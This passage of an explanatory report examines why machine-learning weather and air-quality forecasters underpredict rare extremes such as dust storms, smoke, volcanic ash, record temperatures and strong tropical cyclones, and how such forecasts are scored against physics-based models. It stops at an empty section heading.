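# Forecasting rare, severe events with machine learning: volcanic ash, dust storms and wildfire smoke when past examples are few

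## How forecasting models learn from records, and why rare events are hard for them

Volcanic ash, desert dust and wildfire smoke are clouds of fine particles that wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. Ash can stop a jet engine in flight, dust closes roads and airports, and smoke sends people to hospital in cities far from the fire. Weather and air-quality services forecast all three, usually a few days ahead. For decades they relied on physics-based models alone. These models start from an estimate of the air's current state and compute its future state using equations of motion, transport and chemistry.

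Learned forecasters are newer models whose forecasting rules developers fit to past data by machine learning, mostly without building in equations of the atmosphere. They first succeeded on everyday weather. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) dates the breakthrough to 2023, when GraphCast, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather matched or beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' (ECMWF) high-resolution physics-based system at lead times of up to ten days. Such comparisons average over the whole globe and many dates, nearly all of them unremarkable. A warning service needs accurate forecasts on a handful of dates, and a learned forecaster's performance on those depends heavily on its training record and on the error measure its developers trained it to reduce.

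### The record

A learned forecaster needs a record with a value for every variable at every grid point and time step. No network of instruments has ever provided one. Ground stations cluster in cities and rich countries, and a polar-orbiting satellite may pass over a given place once a day, with cloud blocking its view. Forecasting centres fill the gaps with a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather or air composition that blends observations with a physics-based model. The best known is ECMWF's ERA5, which runs from 1940 to the present. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which introduces a later model in the FourCastNet series, explains that ERA5 suits training so well because it uses a single modern numerical model for all decades, which keeps the dynamics in the record consistent.

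The experiments in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) use about 350,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2022, each with 71 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or about 74 million numbers per state. But the weather changes little from one hour to the next, so the record holds fewer independent examples than its size suggests. For rare events, the number of winters matters more than the number of hours, and the record covers only 44 winters.

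Reanalyses also contain errors. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes an apparent fault in GraphCast's near-surface temperatures that turned out to be an error in ERA5. Any model trained on ERA5 is exposed to the same unphysical feature and may or may not learn to ignore it.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep learning for air pollutant forecasting* that air composition has no long, consistent counterpart to ERA5, largely because emissions are so hard to track. A new factory can pollute for months or years before it appears in the emissions inventories that models use. The main global product, the CAMS reanalysis from the European Union's Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, uses satellite measurements of aerosols, but it begins only in 2003 and has a grid spacing of about 80 km.

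### Training, step by step

ECMWF's AIFS-COMPO, which forecasts weather, aerosols and reactive gases together, makes a convenient example, because Harder, Flemming and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-COMPO*, set out the whole recipe. Training repeats one cycle:

1. The program picks a date in the CAMS reanalysis and reads in two states of the atmosphere, one for that time and one for three hours earlier.
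2. A neural network, in essence a long chain of simple calculations with a great many adjustable numbers in it, computes from them a state for three hours later.
3. The program compares this forecast with the reanalysis for the same hour. It takes the difference at every grid point for every variable, squares it, and averages all the squares, with weights for the area of each grid cell and for the variable. The outcome is a single number, the loss.
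4. An optimisation algorithm nudges every adjustable number in the direction that lowers the loss.

The team ran this cycle 250,000 times on data from 2003 to 2023, using 32 dates each time. Those 21 years contain about 61,000 three-hourly states, so each state came up about 130 times on average.

The network predicts three hours ahead. To forecast further, it takes its own output as its next input, repeating this for 40 steps to reach five days. Meteorologists call this rollout, and small errors can grow from step to step. Harder and colleagues therefore fine-tune the trained network, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They first use ECMWF's operational data for 2019 to 2023, because the analyses that start a real forecast differ substantially from the reanalysis. In the final round, they lengthen the rollout from 1 step to 24, or three days, so that errors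 that build up over several steps also count in the loss.

Nothing in the cycle distinguishes a day of catastrophic dust from an ordinary Tuesday. Both enter the loss as terms in an average.

### Why averaged error flattens peaks

Suppose that on a certain kind of day the inputs look the same every time, yet PM2.5 (the mass of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, in micrograms per cubic metre) comes out at 20 in 95% of cases and at 400 in the other 5%, when a fire happens to start upwind. The model has to give one number, *f*. Its average squared error is

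0.95 × (*f* − 20)² + 0.05 × (*f* − 400)²

and the value of *f* that makes this smallest is the mean: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 39. The error there is 6,859, against 7,220 for a forecast of 20 and 137,180 for a forecast of 400. If the developers use absolute error instead, the best forecast is the median, which is 20. On the US air quality index the "hazardous" band for a day's PM2.5 begins at 225.5. Neither forecast comes anywhere near it, on any of these days, including the ones on which 400 arrives.

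*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the mean is the best forecast under squared error and the median is the best under absolute error. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price for 100,000 days and compared several forecasters, including a statistician who knew the underlying process and predicted the true mean every day, and a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97). Someone who forecasts almost nothing every day can win on this measure if the quantity is usually small and occasionally huge, as dust and smoke concentrations are in most places. On squared error the pessimist did worse than the statistician (7.61 against 5.07). Meteorologists prefer squared error. Of 63 papers in *Monthly Weather Review* in 2008 that scored forecasts with measures of this kind, Gneiting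 counted 58 that used it.

If the chance of 400 is *p*, the squared-error forecast is the mean, 20 + 380*p*, which passes the alarm threshold of 225.5 only when *p* exceeds 54%. An emergency planner would presumably want an alarm when the chance of fire is 20% or lower.

Even a flawless network with endless data would produce 39, a concentration that never occurs, because 39 minimises the loss. A model that gave the probabilities themselves, 95% and 5%, would lose no information. Several newer weather systems move towards this by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible futures.

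Errors of position flatten peaks further. Take a forecast that has a storm of the right strength in slightly the wrong place. Under squared error it pays twice, once for the storm that is missing where it should be and once for the storm that is present where it shouldn't be. Forecasters call this the double penalty. Subich and colleagues reduce it to a few lines of algebra. Let the true quantity vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast have standard deviation σ, and let the correlation between the two be ρ. The expected squared error is then

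σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If a feature is only partly predictable, with a correlation of 0.6 say, the best-scoring forecast has 60% of the real variability. A forecast with the full, realistic variability scores worse (0.80 against 0.64).

Squared error penalizes misplaced small features most heavily. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the squared error of a wave of amplitude *A* forecast in the wrong place as *A*²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as a fraction of the wave's full cycle, written as an angle. For a 50 km displacement, the squared error is about 1,600 times as large for a thunderstorm system as for a planetary-scale wave by the paper's approximation, and about 1,300 times as large by the exact cosine. Leaving the wave out altogether gives a squared error of *A*²/2. So once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, around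 33 km for the thunderstorm system, the model scores better by forecasting no storm at all.

Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, when the strength of temperature waves about 400 km long settled at almost exactly the level expected from their predictability. Three and a half days ahead, the operational version underestimated the strength of Storm Eunice, which struck north-west Europe in February 2022. Physics-based models avoid the problem because they compute the motion of the air directly. Their storms keep a realistic strength even when they are in the wrong place, although the misplacement lowers the models' scores.

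The smoothing can be partly corrected. Subich and colleagues rewrote the loss so that errors of strength and errors of position no longer trade off against each other, then fine-tuned GraphCast with it for about 26 GPU-days. The finest scale that the model effectively resolves went from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds improved. The choice of loss therefore causes some of the shortfall on extremes, which direct tests on record-breaking heat, cold and wind have since measured. A better loss cannot supply events that are missing from the record, and the number missing depends on the hazard.

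### What puts the particles into the air

The source term is how much ash, dust or smoke enters the air, where, when and at what height. Once the particles are in the air, wind and rain act on all three in much the same way, and predicting their spread depends mostly on a good weather forecast. The three differ in how well forecasters can estimate the source term from ordinary weather data.

Dust storms are the easiest of the three hazards for a model to learn, because wind raises the dust from dry, bare soil that stays in the same place. According to *The population affected by dust in China in the springtime*, the Taklamakan and Gobi deserts together account for over 90% of China's annual dust emissions, and about two-thirds of the country's dust storms come in spring, when weather fronts and the Mongolian cyclone are active. A model whose inputs include wind, soil moisture and location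 has data on most of the causes.

Smoke needs fuel and an ignition. Weather dries the fuel and drives the flames, so it is a good guide to how bad a fire would be, but a much poorer one to whether lightning or a careless camper will start a fire on a given afternoon. Once a fire has started, satellites can measure its heat. Calum Cunningham of the University of Tasmania told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, that this heat "directly relates to the amount of biomass burned and the emissions released". Forecasters can therefore use it to estimate the source term (the amount of smoke the fire emits), though the estimate comes a few hours late.

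Ash depends on an eruption, and the weather just before an eruption looks like the weather on any other day. A model with only meteorological inputs can therefore do no better than forecast clean air, which will nearly always be right. Useful forecasting starts once the volcano erupts. The task is then to predict how ash travels from a known location, but the mass of ash emitted per second and the height it reaches are uncertain. The height matters because winds at 5 km and 12 km can blow in different directions. Height records are incomplete even for past eruptions. Aubry, Sigl and colleagues (2026), in *Stratospheric aerosol forcing for CMIP7 (part 2)*, compiled an inventory of volcanic sulphur dioxide for climate models and found that the satellite database they started from uses a default of 10 km above the vent for explosive eruptions whose height nobody observed.

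### How many severe cases there are

Dust storms are common in dust source regions. Station records for 2001 to 2017 in *Drivers of recent decline in dust activity over East Asia* show up to 26 dust-storm days a year in the Tarim Basin and the Gobi, 1 to 5 in the neighbouring sandy lands, and fewer than one to the east and south. Over the 17 years, that is roughly 440 days at the dustiest places and fewer than 17 at a station further east. When milder events such as blowing and floating dust are included, dust occurs on more than 120 days a year in the world's main source regions, according to the 1979–2023 station record in *Dust storms*.

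The worst dust storms are much rarer. The World Meteorological Organization's *Airborne Dust Bulletin No. 10* (2026) ranks a 2025 dust intrusion as China's worst in a decade. In El Paso, Texas, the hourly concentration of PM10 (particles smaller than 10 micrometres) reached 8,142 micrograms per cubic metre on 18 March 2025. According to Meteorological Technology International, this was the highest value in Texas since hourly monitoring began around 27 years ago. A model trained on Texan data up to the day before would have had no example of a concentration that high.

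Cunningham and his colleagues identified 2,913 extreme fire events between 2003 and 2023, or about 140 a year, according to The Conversation's *Extreme wildfires have doubled in just 20 years*. These were the top 0.01%, by energy released, of some 30 million events that NASA's MODIS instruments detected. The researchers added up the heat for each day in blocks 20 km across, so one long-burning fire may well appear several times. They also ranked events by heat rather than by the smoke that reached towns downwind, and any one town has had far fewer smoke events.

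Explosive eruptions are even rarer. Aubry and colleagues list 317 from 1979 to 2023, about seven a year, that measured at least 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a scale on which each step at this level means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Their list records sulphur dioxide, so it is only a proxy for ash. From geological records, they estimate return periods of 1.7 years for VEI 4, 16 years for VEI 5 and 106 years for VEI 6. At those rates, 45 years of satellite data should include around 26 eruptions of VEI 4 and about three of VEI 5, and may or may not include one of VEI 6. Fewer eruptions are well documented. The *Independent Volcanic Eruption Source Parameter Archive*, which collects eruptions for which volcanologists have separate estimates of how much material went up and how high it rose, holds 134 events.

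### Rare, absent and changed

Forecasting an event that is rare in the training record is a different problem from forecasting one that is absent from it. A few hundred dust-storm days are a small share of the data, and a model that gives every day equal weight will lean towards moderate conditions, as Tao and colleagues note. To counter this, developers can draw those days more often in training or give them more weight in the loss. Researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training record lacks it. For these events, developers have no examples to reweight, so the model has to extrapolate, that is, to predict values or conditions beyond the range of its training data. Its behaviour when it extrapolates is mostly an unintended result of its architecture.

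An event missing from one record may be common in another. A town east of the Chinese deserts may have no severe storm in its own data while a station in the Tarim Basin has hundreds, which makes borrowing examples from elsewhere attractive. Tao and colleagues point out that fires and dust storms in places without instruments never enter the training data. They add that satellite measurements of the atmosphere are missing from 60 to 70% of scenes, and that heavy pollution often comes with cloud or thick smoke that blocks the view. Measurements are therefore disproportionately missing on the days of most interest.

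A model can fail even on a type of event with many past examples if conditions have changed since training. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, and a case unlike anything in the training data is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the data by a joint probability *P*(*x*, *y*) of inputs *x* and outcomes *y*. This is the product of *P*(*x*), how often each set of inputs occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*), how likely each outcome is given those inputs. Statisticians classify shifts by which of these parts changes.

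In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, a dust model may need to forecast dust from a windstorm stronger than any in its record. Wind lifts soil by the same physics as before, but the model has never applied its learned rule at that wind speed.

A label shift is a change in how often an outcome occurs, while the conditions that go with each outcome stay the same. Wildfire is a likely example, since Cunningham's team found that the number of extreme fires had doubled over the two decades. If the 5% in the worked example became 10%, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error would rise from 39 to 58, but a model trained on the old record would still forecast 39.

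In a concept shift, the same inputs start to lead to a different outcome. An eruption causes one for a model with only weather inputs, because a north-westerly wind from Iceland that has brought clean air to Europe for years starts to bring ash. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks students' learning, suggests that concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because models are trained to estimate the relation between inputs and outcome. For ash, adding the eruption to the inputs makes the relation stable again, but good data on the eruption are hard to get.

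Real cases rarely fit a single definition. El Paso had 50 days of dust in 2025, more than double its annual average, and the storms were unusually intense and long. The frequency of dust changed, and very probably a forecasting model's inputs did too.

### Scoring a warning

Average error is a poor guide to whether a model gives useful warnings, so forecasters usually use a threshold to turn each forecast into a yes or no, then count hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a severe event that the model forecast, a miss is one it failed to forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast event that didn't happen. Recall is the share of real events that the model forecast, or hits / (hits + misses). Precision is the share of forecast events that were real, or hits / (hits + false alarms). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The threat score, which meteorologists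 also call the critical success index, is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Here are three invented forecasters over the same 1,000 days, of which 10 were severe.

| | Never warns | Warns sparingly | Warns freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
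| Threat score | 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Share of days correct | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

By share of days correct, the forecaster who never warns ties with the one who catches six events out of ten. The other scores separate the two because they leave out quiet days correctly forecast as quiet. F1 and the threat score always rank forecasters in the same order, since each is an increasing function of the other, and both count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Few users would agree, because losing an engine to ash harms an airline more than cancelling a flight unnecessarily. For many purposes, the forecaster who warns freely is therefore better despite the lower F1.

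A service that knows its model underestimates peaks can also lower its warning threshold to 39. In the example above, it would then catch every fire, but 19 in 20 warnings would be false.

Finally, it matters whether a score counts events or table rows. An event is one whole eruption, dust storm or smoke episode. A storm that crosses 20 stations and lasts ten hours adds 200 rows to a table of hourly station records, but a recall of 0.90 over those rows measures performance on only one storm. With ten separate events, each additional hit raises recall by 0.1, so the confidence interval is wide.

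## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind: AI weather models against a physics-based model

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of land temperatures and winds that broke local records in the training data. They compared GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. HRES forecast these record-breaking events better than all three AI models. Other groups have since disputed the interpretation of this result, and newer AI models have done better.

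### Building a test out of records

Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. They used data from 1979 to 2017, the years on which developers trained most of these models. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond the limit for its cell and month counts as a record, so an unusually warm January day can count just as a July heatwave can. The limits stay fixed after 2017 because nobody retrains the models after each new record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

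Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. (Error here means root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.) For record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five.

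The ranking held in 2018, when the Pacific was in a different phase of the El Niño cycle, and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when the team defined records by a 31-day running window instead of the calendar month, and when they kept only the largest exceedance per grid cell and month.

### Errors that grow with the margin

The three learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. The physics-based model, HRES, underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

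Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a "soft cap", meaning that the models behave as if their forecasts for a place could not go far beyond the most extreme value there in the training data. HRES has no such limit because its equations apply at any temperature. The learned models also forecast fewer records than ERA5 contains, which gave them low recall, while HRES forecast about as many records as its own reference data contains.

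In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records, about three-quarters of them correctly, compared with 7,754 records in ERA5. Its forecasts can't be strictly capped at the local maximum, since they regularly exceeded it, though not often enough.

Averaging, in which squared-error training mutes peaks, is a rival explanation. It should flatten forecasts more at longer lead times, as uncertainty grows, whereas a cap set by the training data should be the same at two days as at ten. The number of wind records FuXi forecast fell from 1,096 at two days to 38 at ten, and the number of cold records fell from 694 to 19, which fits averaging well. But Pangu-Weather's wind count rose slightly over the same range, and HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, when there is the least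 uncertainty to average over. Both findings fit averaging poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the learned models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned the same biases from the same data. Their evidence for shared errors is weak. They marked each forecast as 1 if it exceeded the record and 0 if not, then found positive correlations between the models. Reasonably good forecasts would be correlated in this way even if their errors were unrelated, because they would all forecast records where records occurred.

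### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on days when a record fell leaves out false alarms. In a town with three record days in a year, a forecaster who predicts a record every day catches all three, while one who predicts four records and gets two right misses one. The first scores better on the record days, but over the whole year the first raises 362 false alarms and the second only two.

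Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it more cleanly with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal (variance 1/3), which a perfect forecaster can see, and noise (variance 2/3), which nobody can. The perfect forecaster issues the signal as the forecast, while an "extremist" issues the signal plus 2.5, which is far too high. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

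In the same simulation, errors grow with the margin. When the outcome is *y*, the perfect forecast averages *y*/3, so it falls short by 2*y*/3, which is 1 when the outcome is 1.5 and 2 when it is 3. The shortfall grows linearly even though this forecaster uses all the available information and nothing caps the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that raising the threshold for an extreme can only increase the shortfall or leave it the same, because the forecast stays the same while the average of the remaining outcomes rises. Errors that grow linearly therefore don't prove that forecasts are capped.

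But selection affects HRES too. A single run of a perfect physics-based model is one outcome drawn at random from the correct distribution. It equals the signal plus fresh noise, and that noise averages zero whatever the real outcome is. On occasions when the outcome is *y*, such a run also averages *y*/3. Selection alone therefore explains why the learned models' errors grow with the margin, but not why HRES's errors grow so much less. Either a real weakness of learned models beyond their training range or a scoring method that favours HRES would explain the difference.

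The standard remedy is to group cases by what the model forecast. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with a supermarket. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so looking only at unsold items makes the forecasts seem too high. The fair check is to take all items with a forecast of, say, ten and see whether they sold ten on average.

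Zhang and colleagues also compared errors in only the cases where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller error. This rules out the simplest form of the dilemma, in which HRES wins by forecasting records everywhere. However, this set is much smaller and excludes every record that either model missed, so it tests intensity and provides little evidence about the undercount. The team also drew precision-recall curves, which account for false alarms, by shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down by multiples of their usual spread and recalculating precision and recall each time. HRES had higher precision at equal recall.

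### Two versions of the truth

Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the standard learned models against ERA5. They scored HRES against its own analysis, which is the estimate of current conditions that each HRES run starts from. The two datasets often differ on which events are records. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' rerun, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records and the HRES analysis has 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both.

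The rerun scored every model against both. The table gives the root mean square error of two-day forecasts for the record-breaking events of 2020 in ERA5, in kelvin for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on HRES analysis | Cold, scored on ERA5 | Cold, scored on HRES analysis | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
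| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Which model forecasts temperature more accurately depends on whether the forecasts are checked against ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The learned models' heat errors are nearly the same against both, but HRES's error is less than half as large against its own analysis, probably because a two-day forecast still resembles the analysis it started from, including its quirks. The ranking also reverses in cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record. Against ERA5, GraphCast's error is 1.07 K and HRES's is 1.31 K, while against the HRES analysis they are 1.09 K and 0.90 K.

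Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the HRES analysis as the truth for all three. HRES still forecast the records better. That result is stronger than it looks, because Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include both test years.

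The case for HRES is stronger for wind, where it has the smallest error on observed records whether forecasts are checked against ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The forecaster's dilemma may still play a part. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, while ERA5 has 2,676, and only about a quarter of the HRES forecasts were correct when checked against ERA5. When both HRES and a learned model forecast a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5, but results against the HRES analysis were mixed.

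### How much the benchmark can carry

The count of 162,751 heat records overstates the evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, one event can be counted many times in neighbouring cells. At this resolution, a heatwave 1,000 km across covers roughly 1,800 grid cells at middle latitudes. If it breaks the record three times in each cell, it adds about 5,500 records, so thirty such heatwaves would account for the whole total. Keeping one record per cell and month removes repetition in time but not in space. The confidence bands, which rely on a very large number of records, are therefore probably too narrow. The agreement between 2018 and 2020 is better evidence, but it covers only two years.

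A local record may also be less unusual to the model than it is to the place. Each of these models applies one set of learned rules to the whole globe, so a temperature that is new for one town may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres south. Learning from other regions may be why GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. The benchmark therefore mixes conditions that are new to the model with conditions that are new only to the place. The GraphCast version that produced the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may already have been equalled or beaten in its training data for 2018 and 2019.

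The team left out precipitation because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University called extreme rainfall an important area for future research. In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University described the three learned models as an "older generation". They date from 2022 and 2023, and each gives a single forecast instead of a range. Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the study, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

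### Low forecasts that still contain a warning

A forecast that is always too low on extreme days can still be useful, provided it is higher on those days than on others. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured this usefulness in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. At each grid point, they paired a model's forecasts for 2020 with the outcomes and fitted a probability distribution of outcomes to each forecast value. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not imply lower outcomes. They applied the same procedure to HRES and the learned models, then scored the resulting distributions for values beyond the record.

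GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The variables included rainfall, but the forecasts were scored against ERA5, whose rainfall Zhang and colleagues distrusted. The team fitted the distributions to the same year they scored, so the scores show how good a model's forecasts could be after ideal correction. A forecasting centre would have to fit the correction on earlier years. In a parallel test on 2022, all models started from the same ECMWF analysis and were scored against it. HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead overall.

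### Ensembles on record days

The newest learned forecasters produce ensembles, so a test can ask what probability they gave to a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score for a heat record *r* is

∫ from *r* to ∞ of [*F*(*z*) − **1**(*x* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, *x* is the value that occurred, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. On a day without a record, the score penalises any probability the forecast gave to values above *r*. On a record day it penalises too little probability on the levels that the temperature reached, and too much on levels beyond. Every day counts, so a forecaster who always predicts a record scores badly.

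In forecasts two days ahead, scored against ERA5, the four learned ensembles improved on the physics-based one by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. For wind, three of them improved on it by 16 to 19%, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. The advantages generally shrank with lead time, and at ten days they were 2 to 10% for heat.

About 99% of the heat improvement from Google's WeatherNext 2 came from days when no record fell, because it raised fewer false alarms. On record days, its overall error was 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Measured against the HRES analysis, the other three learned ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based one on heat that only narrowly broke the old record, though most did better at larger margins. Evidence for the largest margins is limited, because only 28 heat cases in all of 2022 exceeded a record by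 more than two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum, and several of those may belong to the same heatwave.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested heat forecasts on a finer grid, using the HRES analysis as the truth. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, so many of its misses came from forecasts that were too cool and too narrowly spread. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the learned ones when false alarms were counted.

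Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, which avoids choosing between the two gridded datasets. WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours for forecasting whether a record would be broken. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of its ensemble.

They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because HRES gives one possible future, while the older learned models give an average. They note that HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble on more than 80% of record days. A random pick from that ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time, so HRES must also differ from the ensemble in some other way. Possible reasons are its finer grid and its closeness to the analysis used as the truth.

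*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) scored models on individual disasters from 2020 to 2024, and added ordinary days to counter the forecaster's dilemma. One case is the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke local records by up to 5 °C. ECMWF's learned model AIFS forecast the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not. None of the three beat HRES at forecasting how warm the nights stayed, which matters because people who cannot cool down overnight are more likely to die. McGovern and colleagues note that recent models sometimes train on the whole ERA5 archive. The training data of any such model included the 2021 heatwave.

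## Tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Forecasting a record temperature in one town is a weak test of extrapolation if the model's training data include hotter days a few hundred kilometres away. A cleaner test is to remove a class of events from the training data, train the model from scratch, and see how well it forecasts those events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Forecasters grade these storms by wind speed, from Category 1 (64 to 82 knots) to Category 5 (above 136 knots). Another measure of strength is the air pressure at the centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

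### Deleting the strong storms

The team used the original FourCastNet, which takes 20 weather variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. The training data were about 54,000 ERA5 states, taken every six hours from 1979 to 2015. The researchers deleted the entire global state whenever sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. They also deleted the two states before it, because training includes forecasts two steps ahead and the storm would still have appeared as a target. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly every cyclone of Category 3 or above.

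A model trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone, so the team made a control dataset of the same size and seasonal mix as the first by deleting states at random while keeping all the strong storms. Two more datasets lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each of the five datasets, including the full record, using different random starting weights. This took about 700 GPU-days in all. They trained new networks instead of fine-tuning the published FourCastNet because it had already been trained on the storms.

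The test set was the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although five to seven storms a year actually reach that category. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core, and *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that ERA5 understates cyclone intensity. The whole experiment therefore uses storms weaker than the real ones. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting states, or 5,100 forecasts for each dataset. The team ran the forecasts twice, starting one day before and one day after the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa.

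### What each version forecast

Sun and colleagues compared the versions by the pressure their forecasts reached.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Follow the intensification fairly well, but consistently too weak |
| Random quarter deleted | About the same as with all data |
| No strong storms anywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa; storms that are already strong weaken |
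| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Every storm there intensifies, many to well below 970 hPa; about as good as with all data for 3 of 13 storms |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Every storm there intensifies, many to well below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with all data |

Every test storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, so a forecast that stops near 980 hPa is at least 10 hPa too weak. The error was larger for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Nearly all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on all data took Lee below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept it above 980 hPa for five days. These forecasts were at least 20 hPa too weak, since Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give ERA5's value as 960 hPa in an article for SIAM News.

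The forecasts for storms that were already strong are more worrying for a warning service. When the starting state contained a cyclone deeper than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on. None of their 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest pressures in ERA5. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable. Nothing in the output marked the forecasts as unreliable, so a user would have seen only a prediction of a moderate storm.

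This evidence is stronger than the record benchmark's because the forecaster's dilemma can't explain it. All the versions were tested on the same 20 storms, and the failing version differs from the random control only in the deletion of strong storms. The networks did go slightly past their tropical limit of 988 hPa, to about 980 hPa, which resembles the "soft cap" that Zhang and colleagues proposed for heat and wind.

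### Why global scores hardly changed

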